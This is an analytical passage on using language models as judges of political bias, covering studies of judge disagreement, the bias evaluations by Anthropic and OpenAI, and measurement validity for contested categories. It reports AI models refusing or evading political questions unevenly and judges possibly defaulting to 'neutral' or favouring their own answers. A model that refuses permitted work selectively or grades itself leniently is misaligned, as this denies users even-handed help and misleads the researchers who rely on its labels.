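Judges can also differ in how readily they call a text biased. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared Wikipedia's articles about 1,394 government politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Four judges rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". The table shows how often each judge called an article neutral.

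| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

A researcher using only Claude would report that most Wikipedia articles about politicians are biased, while one using only DeepSeek would report that about one in ten are. Agreement among the four judges, measured by alpha, was 0.40. All four were recent models given the same written definition of neutrality, so better models and a shared codebook did not lead the judges to apply the same threshold for bias.

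A judge that finds bias everywhere is partisan only if it is stricter with one side, and these percentages don't show that. All four judges agreed that Grokipedia was the less neutral encyclopedia, so the comparison was much more robust than the absolute figures. The result also held without the definition, which came from Wikipedia's own policy, with 86 percent of the labels unchanged on 100 pairs of articles.

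Vlahos and colleagues also combined the ratings with experts' placements of the politicians' parties. In the judges' ratings, Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that these patterns "are not an artifact of rater bias", since even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grok's rating is good evidence against self-preference, but the conclusion is too strong because all four judges could still share a political lean. If they all tended to read praise of tax cuts as bias and praise of equal marriage as plain description, their ratings would show part of the same pattern. Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared the ratings with human coders'.

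### Television news

A study of American television is more reassuring because it included human coders. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They trained a smaller program on those scores and applied it to 408,464 episodes from 2013 to 2025. They report high agreement between GPT-4o and trained human raters. The findings also held when they repeated the main analyses on a random subset of the data with four other models of differing political leanings.

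This is good evidence that the choice of model did not drive the results, especially the changes over time, because any constant lean in a model's scores cancels out when periods are compared. MSNBC's average score fell from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, while Fox News's rose from 68.6 to 74.9.

It is harder to compare how partisan the two stations are, because the comparison depends on the midpoint. In 2017–2020, Fox was 24.9 points from 50 and MSNBC was 15.7 points from it. The two would be equally partisan if a neutral broadcast scored 54.6. If a neutral broadcast instead scored below 50, an error in the same direction as the one in PoliticsBench, the real difference would be larger than the reported one. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed very close to 50, which suggests that the midpoint is about right if those networks are neutral. Viewers dispute their neutrality too, so the human ratings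 are stronger support for the midpoint, particularly if the raters had mixed politics.

### Hiding and swapping names

The best evidence against a large source effect in a recent judge comes from Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*. They asked seven models to analyse invented conflicts between two countries, then swapped the countries and asked again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries. A judge biased towards Russia or Ukraine, for example, might miss an unfair difference that matched its bias.

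To check, Abboud and colleagues had the judge rescore some of the pairs with the country names hidden. On a consistency measure where 1 is perfect, scores with and without names matched at 0.97, compared with 0.99 when the judge repeated the scoring with the names visible. Hiding the names therefore made little difference beyond the judge's ordinary instability. It lowered scores for countries in conflict by only 0.20 points more than scores for fictional countries, while the differences the study was designed to detect, between real tensions and control pairs, ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points.

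The judge, Claude, agreed less with people on hard cases. Two people also scored 50 pairs, half chosen at random and half because they were likely to cause disagreement. On the random half, weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.69 between Claude and the people and 0.81 between the two people. Over all 50 pairs, the figures were 0.50 and 0.75. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order.

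Several things could explain why names mattered so little here and so much in the Austrian experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 is a newer and more capable model. It also compared two long answers side by side on five defined qualities and had to support each score with quotations, whereas the older models read one short and often ambiguous sentence. No study has varied these conditions separately, so the Poli-Bias result does not justify skipping the test on other material.

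Researchers can easily test whether naming the source changes the model's labels. The University of Zurich recommends running each text through the model twice, once with the source and once without. If the codebook makes the source irrelevant, the labels should match apart from the usual variation between runs, and the researcher can leave the source out of the final coding. If the source is relevant, human coders and the judge should both see it. Otherwise some of their disagreements will come from having different information.

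Removing a name can also make a sentence unclear, so a changed label may reflect lost context. Swapping one party's name for another avoids this, because both versions contain the same kind of information. But swapping can produce surprising combinations, such as a Green politician who demands fewer immigrants, and a judge may react to the mismatch, as DeepSeek did with the Chinese supporter of Taiwan. When removal and swapping give similar results, the researcher can be more confident in both.

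Neither method hides politics that is part of the wording, such as the choice between "illegals" and "undocumented".

### When a judge declines to answer

Models sometimes refuse to discuss offensive or politically sensitive material. If a judge refuses while coding, the affected texts get no label, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. In a study of hate speech, the judge may refuse most often on the posts that are most important to count.

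There is little direct evidence on refusals by political coders, but Poli-Bias shows that models can refuse unevenly when answering questions. Some tested models rejected the premise of a hypothetical scenario, for example by insisting that the events described had not happened. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of pairs involving tension or conflict. A larger Qwen model did so in 14.2 percent, and no other model exceeded 2.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also refused often, but usually for both countries.

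The same unevenness in a coder would distort comparisons. Suppose a researcher has 500 posts about each of two countries, and 100 in each group are hostile. A judge declines to code half of the hostile posts about the first country and codes everything else correctly. Among the labeled posts, 50 of 450 are hostile to the first country, or 11 percent, compared with 20 percent for the second. Checking the judge's accuracy on the posts it coded would not reveal this distortion, because every label is correct.

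A judge may also give a text a safe label, such as "neutral", instead of refusing to code it. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's high rate of "neutral" ratings could be connected with its restrictions on political subjects, but they did not test this. Researchers can count open refusals by party, country or topic and have people code those texts. To find hidden refusals, people also need to code a sample of the texts that the judge labelled neutral.

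## Grading AI answers for political bias

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an evaluation of political bias in chatbots' answers, and each used its own model as the judge. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), grading thousands of prompts by hand would have taken far too much labour. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the aim of building an automated test that the company can run continually to track its models.

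The scores also matter commercially. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideology ahead of accuracy, as the journalist Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. Each company therefore had a stake in the result, in addition to writing the rules and supplying the judge.

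### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic tests whether a chatbot helps both sides of a dispute equally well. The test set has 1,350 pairs of requests, which combine 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or evaluating evidence. The two requests in a pair are for the same kind of help but take opposing sides, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policy.

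Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three criteria. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the code, explains how the grades become scores.

| Criterion | What the judge decides | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or both are similarly helpful | The judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50% |
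| Opposing perspectives | How much an answer hedges, from 1 to 5 | A 4 or 5 |
| Refusals | How far an answer complies with the request | The least compliant grades |

On even-handedness, the main criterion, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The judge scored two competitors slightly above its own answers, but that can't rule out self-preference. The Claude models also ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt.

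The even-handedness score does not show which side the failures favour. A score of 94 percent means that about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed, but the score would be the same whether all 81 favoured the left or the failures were split evenly between left and right. The judge's choice between A and B contains that information, but the headline figure does not include it.

The second criterion is harder to interpret. An answer gets a 5 if it hedges so heavily that its position is hard to make out. Anthropic treats a high result as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, at 46 percent. But a user who asked for a persuasive essay may think an answer with the same hedging only partly does what they asked.

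### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics to test how a chatbot's responses change with the slant of the question. Each topic has five versions: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and charged. The charged conservative question about the border begins "Our country is being invaded", while the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

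The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias.

| Axis | What the judge penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's slant |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view when the user did not ask for one side |
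| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The judge lists the problems on each axis, scores each axis, and then gives an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and used them to develop the rubric and to check the judge's scores while refining the instructions.

Even the reference answers do not score 0. Like the balanced control answer in Khetan and Khetan's benchmark, they show how much of a score comes from the judge's strictness. If they averaged 0.03, for instance, strictness would account for 0.03 of a chatbot's 0.10, leaving 0.07 to explain. But OpenAI wrote both the reference answers and the rubric, so the reference answers can show only that the judge follows OpenAI's own idea of objectivity.

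In the least favourable results, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than the older ones. The models were least objective on charged liberal questions. One of the GPT-5 models was also the judge, so self-preference could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI gave no figures for the judge's agreement with people or with another company's model, so there is less evidence for its reliability than for that of Anthropic's judge.

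### What 92 percent agreement is worth

Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade each chatbot's answers to the same 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders agreed with one another 85 percent of the time in what Anthropic describes as a similar exercise. The company concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

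Most pairs pass, so two judges would often agree by chance. The next table converts 92 percent agreement to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, assuming both judges pass the same share of pairs. These values are calculated from the kappa formula and were not published by Anthropic.

| Share of pairs each judge passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 92% agreement |
|---|---|---|
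| 80% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

Anthropic's documentation gives a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.76 between the two Claude models, but not each judge's pass rate. A kappa of 0.55 is consistent with a pass rate of about 90 percent, close to the average of the six published scores (89.5).

At that pass rate, each judge would fail ten pairs in every 100, and they would agree on only six of those failures. A developer who wanted to fix the biased answers would get a noticeably different list from each judge.

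Anthropic notes that its agreement figures are hard to interpret because passes and failures are imbalanced, and regards the comparison with people as the better guide. That comparison works only if the human grades had a similar mix of passes and failures. If people passed half of their pairs, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, higher than Claude and GPT-5 achieved, but if they passed 90 percent, it would give 0.17. Anthropic compared people with people and models with models, but reported no figure for agreement between a model and a person, which would show whether the judge grades as people do.

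Anthropic compared the overall scores that different judges gave each chatbot and found a correlation above 0.99 between the two Claude judges on even-handedness, and 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they seem to rest on six chatbots. With six points, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for 0.86 of roughly 0.16 to 0.98.

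Llama 4's low score also inflates any such correlation. If a second judge gave Llama 4 the same 66 percent but reversed the order of the other five chatbots, so that GPT-5 got 97 and Gemini got 89, its scores would still correlate at 0.90 with Claude's. Two judges can therefore correlate highly even if they agree only that Llama 4 ranks last.

Claude's and GPT-5's grades for opposing perspectives correlated at 0.76 after Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off to match GPT-5's labels. Anthropic counted an answer as hedged if Claude gave that a probability of at least 10 percent, instead of the normal 50. GPT-5 evidently labelled many answers as hedged that Claude would not have at the normal cut-off. The published percentages use the normal cut-off, so they would probably be higher with GPT-5 as the judge.

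### Scores near 100 percent

Newer Claude models score higher on the same 1,350 pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports an even-handedness score of 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The score improved mainly on requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Anthropic identifies the judge only as "a Claude grader" and reports no agreement figures for it alongside the new scores.

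The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The comparison is informative because both models faced the same test. But the failure rate itself is now harder to validate, because two judges who each failed 1.7 percent of pairs at random would still agree on about 97 percent of them. It would be useful for people to grade every pair that at least one judge failed, plus a random sample of the rest.

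The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic published an even-handedness score of 99 percent for its 5.5 models that October. The site ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own through two of those models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. This is mildly reassuring about self-preference, but even 36 passes out of 36 would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 90 percent.

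### The dispute over Llama 4

GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4's even-handedness. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two patterns that staff found when they read the disputed pairs.

In the first pattern, one of the two answers was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. For example, a chatbot might write a detailed case for stricter gun laws, but when another user asks for the case against them, reply that the issue is complex and people hold different views. In the second pattern, both users got real help, but one answer had clearly better arguments, evidence or structure. Claude failed pairs of both kinds, while GPT-5 sometimes passed them.

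The two judges applied different standards of even-handedness. One considered a chatbot even-handed if it treated both users civilly and turned neither away. Claude also required it to give both users equally good material, which is closer to Anthropic's written rubric because the rubric covers evidence and persuasiveness. Still, Llama 4's score of 66 percent depends on Claude's reading, and many people would call fewer answers "biased".

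Running both judges again would reproduce this disagreement, and averaging their scores would produce a number that fits neither definition. The remedy is to add a codebook rule for this case, such as "a reply that only notes the issue's complexity counts as no help".

### The same rubric in 16 languages

Judge models also gave different ratings when other researchers reused Anthropic's rubric. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. Before choosing a judge, they compared three candidates on 2,419 pairs of texts. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 percent of the pairs even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 percent that way.

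| Pair of judges | Kappa for even-handedness | Correlation of refusal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Command A and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Command A and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | −0.35 |

The pass rates and kappa imply that Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.28. Command A apparently applied the refusal scale in reverse. It also rated its own texts even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Those judges showed almost no such difference on their own texts.

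Amayuelas and colleagues found 258 pairs that Gemini rated as giving more help to the supporting side and GPT-5.4 mini rated as equal treatment. They read 12 of these and judged that Gemini's rating fit the rubric in 11. In some, the model being graded had listed the opposing arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini had counted any substantial text as help, much as GPT-5 had done with some of Llama 4's answers.

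The instructions may be part of the problem. In the version that Amayuelas and colleagues used, the judge must consider the quality of the answers, but the option for an even-handed pair requires only the "same response type", meaning that the model helped both sides or declined both. These two instructions conflict when the model helps both sides but gives one a better answer.

Gemini, the chosen judge, graded 12,318 pairs. The supporting side got more help in 13.4 percent of them, and the opposing side did in 1.2 percent. Failures were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where the supporting side argued for "gender policies", "migration flows" and "environmental policies". Grades from all three candidate judges showed failures on the same topics and in the same direction, so these results are more reliable than any single pass rate. But no people graded the pairs, and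 the three judges could share a political bias.

A second measure, made without a judge, located each model's neutral texts between its own texts for and against a position. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Some of the effect of language may come from the translated wording, but it is still a good reason not to extend a result from English to other languages. OpenAI, which began with American English, says early results suggest its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions. Even if they are, a chatbot may show more bias in one language than in another.

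### Fewer than one response in 10,000

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses show any signs of political bias.

A rate that low limits the number of false alarms, because a judge that flags fewer than 100 responses in a million must wrongly flag fewer than 100. It doesn't limit how many biased responses the judge misses. Suppose 10,000 of those million responses are about politics, and 500 of those 10,000 are biased. If the judge correctly flagged 90 and missed the other 410, the rate would be 0.009 percent.

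The figure is also small because its denominator includes all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. In the constructed example, the true rate of bias is 0.05 percent among all responses but 5 percent among political ones, and the second figure matters more to someone who asks about politics.

To estimate how many biased responses the judge missed, people would have to read a random sample of the political responses it passed. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 biased ones. If careful readers found none in 300, they could be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the political responses the judge passed were biased.

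### What people see in the same kind of answer

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used people as judges. They had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, for a total of 180,126 assessments. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by xAI's, and rated Google's the least slanted.

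These results seem to conflict with the 96 percent Claude gave Grok and with OpenAI's finding of little bias in its own models. The human study came out in May 2025 and tested earlier models, which may explain some of the difference. It also measured something different from Anthropic's test. A chatbot could pass that test by writing equally strong essays for and against the death penalty, then argue for abolition when a user asks whether to keep it. Most readers would notice a slant in that answer. An Alibaba model in the study argued for abolition when asked this question, and respondents placed its answer on the left.

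The study also found that language models were poor at judging whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Hall told Harrison, "You can't use an AI to predict user perceptions accurately right now." That is a serious objection to a developer using its own model to grade its chatbot, if the aim is to find out what users will consider fair. The finding predates the current models, which may do better, but neither company compared its model's grades with users' judgments in its evaluation to find out.

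Hall accepts that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. He suggests that companies survey small groups of users from time to time and train models on their responses. He concedes that people may see a correct answer as biased, so perceived slant can't be the only standard. Climate sceptics, for example, might well see an answer as slanted if it states that humans cause climate change.

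### An audit with a human check

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared model judges with a person. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six chatbots in which the user revealed a randomly assigned view, for example on abortion, and then pressed for a direct answer. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored that position from 0 to 10.

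A human coder checked a subsample of 700 classifications. The judges' position scores correlated at 0.92 with each other but at 0.74 with the coder's. Weighted kappa between the judges and the coder was 0.71, and their scores were within one point of each other on 78 percent of the answers. The other 22 percent matter because a two-point difference can move an answer from balanced to partisan. With only one human coder, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from answers on which people would also disagree.

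Both judges were also among the six chatbots, so Timoneda repeated the analysis with each judge alone. All the main results held. One judge's favouritism towards its own answers is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this check would not detect a bias that both judges share.

In the audit, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave conservatives were liberal and some conservative, so the difference was mainly in how often it took a position. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations can't detect this kind of unequal treatment, because they use single questions from users who have revealed nothing about themselves beforehand.

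As with Llama 4, the result depends on how the codebook treats an answer that avoids the question. Timoneda counts a reply that sets out both sides without choosing one as a refusal. The same reply would probably score well under OpenAI's rubric, because it penalises a model for stating its own opinion. A third option is to score such a reply as a 5, the middle of the scale. This method makes the Chinese model DeepSeek look fairly moderate on abortion, because it avoided the question about three-quarters of the time. When it did take a position, its average score was 8.2 for strongly liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones.

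## Validity when people dispute the category

Timoneda's audit and OpenAI's rubric define a good answer differently, so they would grade the same evasive answer differently. Better agreement between coders can't settle which definition to use, or even show that coders are measuring what their own definition describes.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

Suppose a researcher replaces the original codebook entry for dehumanisation with a single rule: code "yes" if a post about immigration contains any form of "pour", "flood", "swarm" or "infest". Like the earlier rule about the word "border", this rule would produce perfect agreement. The table compares it with the original entry on four constructed posts.

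| Post | Keyword rule | Codebook entry |
|---|---|---|
| "They are pouring over the border again and nobody stops them." | Yes | No |
| "Volunteers poured coffee for the migrants who crossed last night." | Yes | No |
| "These migrants are rats and should go home." | No | Yes |
| "Migrants swarm across the river every night." | Yes | Yes |

The rule mislabels three of the four posts, including the most plainly dehumanising one. Nakamura and colleagues describe the tradeoff behind such cases, in which mechanical rules are easy to replicate but usually lose part of the concept, while rules that rely more on the reader's judgement capture more of it but produce less agreement. They conclude that any codebook that is both usable and valid will leave some texts ambiguous.

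### Where the political dispute enters

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out the steps from an idea to a label. The table shows these steps for the running example.

| Level | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "dehumanisation" |
| Systematized concept | The researcher's definition: describing immigrants as animals, a disease, objects or a natural force |
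| Indicator | The procedure for applying the definition, such as a codebook given to a model |
| Scores | The labels, such as "no" for the border post |

A judge can go wrong at the last two levels, by working from a prompt that leaves out part of the definition or by misapplying a good prompt. Political disputes mostly arise earlier, when the researcher turns the background concept into a definition. If one researcher thinks "a wave of newcomers" dehumanises people and another doesn't, a judge that follows the first researcher's definition perfectly will look wrong to the second, however good the model is. Adcock and Collier therefore test validity against the systematized concept and treat arguments about the background concept separately.

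The protest datasets described earlier also differ in what they include. According to Halterman and Keith, ACLED excludes demonstrations in favour of a policy, while the Crowd Counting Consortium codes them as rallies, so a judge's instructions need to specify which project's rules apply.

Looking back on the framework, Adcock still holds that researchers should justify a definition by the goals and context of their research rather than claim it is inherently right. A study of how water metaphors spread needs a definition that covers friendly posts, while a study of incitement may need one that requires hostile intent. Interpretive scholars, who study how people understand their own lives, have objected that this approach favours the researcher's meanings over those of the people concerned. Adcock replies that the earlier work did allow for those people's viewpoint, but accepts that the standard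 of measurement validity does not extend to interpretive research. The objection matters for a language model judge when the finding is about people's experience. A researcher who wants to know which posts immigrants find degrading has to ask immigrants, however well a model applies the researcher's definition.

### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what that proper use is. His examples included art and democracy. People who argue about whether a picture is painted in oils can settle the matter by examining the paint, because they agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who argue about whether it is a work of art may disagree about what counts as art.

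To explain how such a dispute can be reasonable, Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. The team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, another for spin, and each team's supporters call it the true champion. The supporters all watch the same bowling but disagree because they rank these qualities differently.

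Gallie listed conditions that such a concept must meet. People must use it to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. Its standards must be open to unpredictable change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept and have some understanding of their criteria. Gallie also required a shared exemplar, such as an admired early team that every side tries to emulate, to show that the sides are arguing about one concept and not using the same name for two.

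"Neutral" fits most of these conditions well. It is a term of praise, and its possible parts include giving each side equal space, following the evidence, and using words that both sides accept. These parts can conflict. For example, an article on climate change that gives sceptics half the space treats the sides equally but misleads readers about the evidence. Similarly, in the dispute over Llama 4, one judge gave more weight to civility and the other to equal help. It is less clear whether everyone who argues about neutrality has a common exemplar in mind.

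"Hate speech" is a term of condemnation, so it fails Gallie's first condition, which requires a term of praise. The rest of his idea applies easily. People weigh the speaker's intent, the target's identity and the likely harm differently, and new slurs keep appearing. Nearly everyone also recognises some clear cases, which serve as a kind of negative exemplar.

"Extremist" fits less well. It can mean that someone's views are far from those of most people, or that someone accepts violence for political ends. A pacifist who wants to abolish private property is an extremist only in the first sense, while a person who firebombs an office over a popular cause may be one only in the second. Gallie would ask whether this is a single contested concept or two concepts with one name. If it is two, the researcher can resolve part of the dispute by coding "distance from majority opinion" and "support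 for violence" separately. People would still disagree about what counts as violence and whose majority matters.

People who dispute a category can still agree about many of the texts in it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), cites a study in eight countries where people differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed everywhere that support for mass murder is very harmful. A judge can therefore score well on a test set of obvious cases even if its labels for disputed cases are not defensible.

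### Testing a judge against a definition

After fixing a definition, the researcher can look for several kinds of evidence that the judge's labels capture it.

Before any model runs, subject experts can check the codebook for missing parts of the concept and material that does not belong. An expert might point out that the dehumanisation entry does not cover "They don't love their children the way we do", which denies people a human feeling without comparing them to anything. Halterman and Keith suggest calling a codebook complete when it covers every aspect that a community of experts considers relevant and that could affect the results. For a contested category, the experts should include people who disagree politically, because experts who share the same politics may all overlook the same gap. Their approval is evidence that the instructions are good, but a model judge can still fail to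 follow them.

Comparing labels with an outside criterion tests them directly. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details, and used this outcome as the criterion. The model's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both the model and the raters had treated negative words as signs of rejection, but in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. Without the outcome, the agreement between model and raters would have looked like modest support for the scores. Political categories seldom have such a criterion. Even a court's ruling that a post is illegal hate speech relies on the court's own definition, which may differ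 from the researcher's.

The judge's scores should also correlate with other measures in the ways the definition predicts. For example, if the people who wrote the posts had also answered a survey about how they see immigrants, those who described immigrants as less than human should write more posts that the judge labels dehumanising. The scores should correlate less with measures of other things, such as anger. A correlation of 0.9 with anger would suggest that the judge is mostly detecting an angry tone. The researcher must choose these expected correlations before seeing the results. They can't include the hypothesis under study, because testing it already depends on the measure being valid.

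In a known-groups check, the researcher picks sets of texts that ought to differ. If extremism means support for violence, a judge should flag far more texts from an armed group's magazine than from a gardening club's newsletter. Although a judge that failed this check would be useless, passing it proves little, because words such as "rifle" would be enough to separate the two. Comparing the armed group with a peaceful party that has similar aims would be much more informative. The choice of groups can also build a political view into the check. If the researcher picks only left-wing groups as the extremists, a judge that treats left-wing vocabulary as extremist will pass.

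Minimal pairs address that problem most directly. The researcher writes two texts that are identical except for the political side, such as "Republicans are a cancer on this country" and the same sentence about Democrats. Under a codebook that covers all groups, both should get the same label. Suppose a judge labels 200 such pairs and gives both texts the same label in 160. In the other 40, it flags only the text about Republicans 30 times and only the text about Democrats 10 times. A judge with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 0.2 percent of the time.

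Passing this test shows that the judge treats the two sides alike, but not that its labels are right, since a judge that always answers "no" would pass too. The test also works only if the two texts are equivalent under the codebook. Many definitions of hate speech protect religious groups but not occupations, so a judge that changes its label when "bankers" replaces "Muslims" may be following the rules. People who disagree about which groups deserve protection will disagree about which swaps are fair.

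### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

Pita argues that agreement with human coders can't show whether a judge applies the concept or relies on a shortcut, a surface feature that tends to accompany the concept. A judge that labels posts "dehumanising" whenever they sound hostile will often match human coders, because many dehumanising posts are hostile. It will mislabel the friendly "wave of newcomers", but a random test sample may contain few posts like that.

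Pita's clearest example comes from outside politics. McCoy and colleagues trained older language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models appeared to do well, so the researchers built test cases where the obvious shortcut, answering "yes" when the sentences share most of their words, gave the wrong answer. Accuracy on these cases fell below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and 97 percent for expert annotators. Current models would probably do much better, but the earlier suggestion uses the same method when it tests a judge on posts where the codebook and the ordinary meaning of "dehumanising" lead to different labels.

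Shortcuts are most damaging when they are linked to the groups a study compares. Pita cites work by Ashwin and colleagues on 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, which trained sociologists had coded for 19 themes. On ten themes, the language models' errors varied with characteristics of the speaker, such as whether they were a refugee. A simpler classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem on only one theme, so the difficulty of the interviews doesn't explain the errors. Ashwin and colleagues did not establish which features misled the models.

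Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, splits a concept into smaller questions that a model can answer from the text. For the running example, these could be:

1. Is the post about immigrants?
2. Does it describe them as animals, a disease, objects or a natural force?
3. Is the description in the author's own words?

The model answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer. A written rule then combines the answers, here by requiring three yeses. Pita would also estimate from human labels how much weight each answer carries in practice. If the answer to the third question carried almost no weight, the human coders might have ignored the exclusion for reported speech, or the question might be badly worded.

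Splitting the decision into smaller questions makes a mistake easier to locate. The researcher can see, for example, that the model mistook a quotation for the author's own view. But the model could still use a shortcut to answer any of these questions, and citing a passage as support doesn't prove that the passage determined the answer. Pita's paper presents no new data and leaves the full demonstration to later work. Pita also accepts that a judge could apply a mistaken theory faithfully, so the method can't settle which definition of dehumanisation is best.

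### One definition or a range of views

Researchers can respond to a disputed category in two main ways, which Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive and descriptive. In the prescriptive approach, researchers fix one definition and ask every coder to apply it. In the descriptive approach, they ask coders for their own views and keep the differences between them.

Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table shows their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

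| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made little difference. People who received it also disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views, so they were probably applying their own views too. A researcher who adds a one-sentence definition to a prompt may likewise be wrong to call the category "defined". The detailed guidelines produced agreement, which is evidence that people can apply one definition consistently, but not that others should accept it.

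Fixing a definition makes most sense when someone has to act on the label. A platform that removes hateful posts needs to treat similar posts alike, and users can read and criticise a published rule. The rules can become very long; Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. But whoever writes the rules decides a political question for everyone else, and may leave out the people most affected. A model judge that applies the rules consistently also applies that decision to every post.

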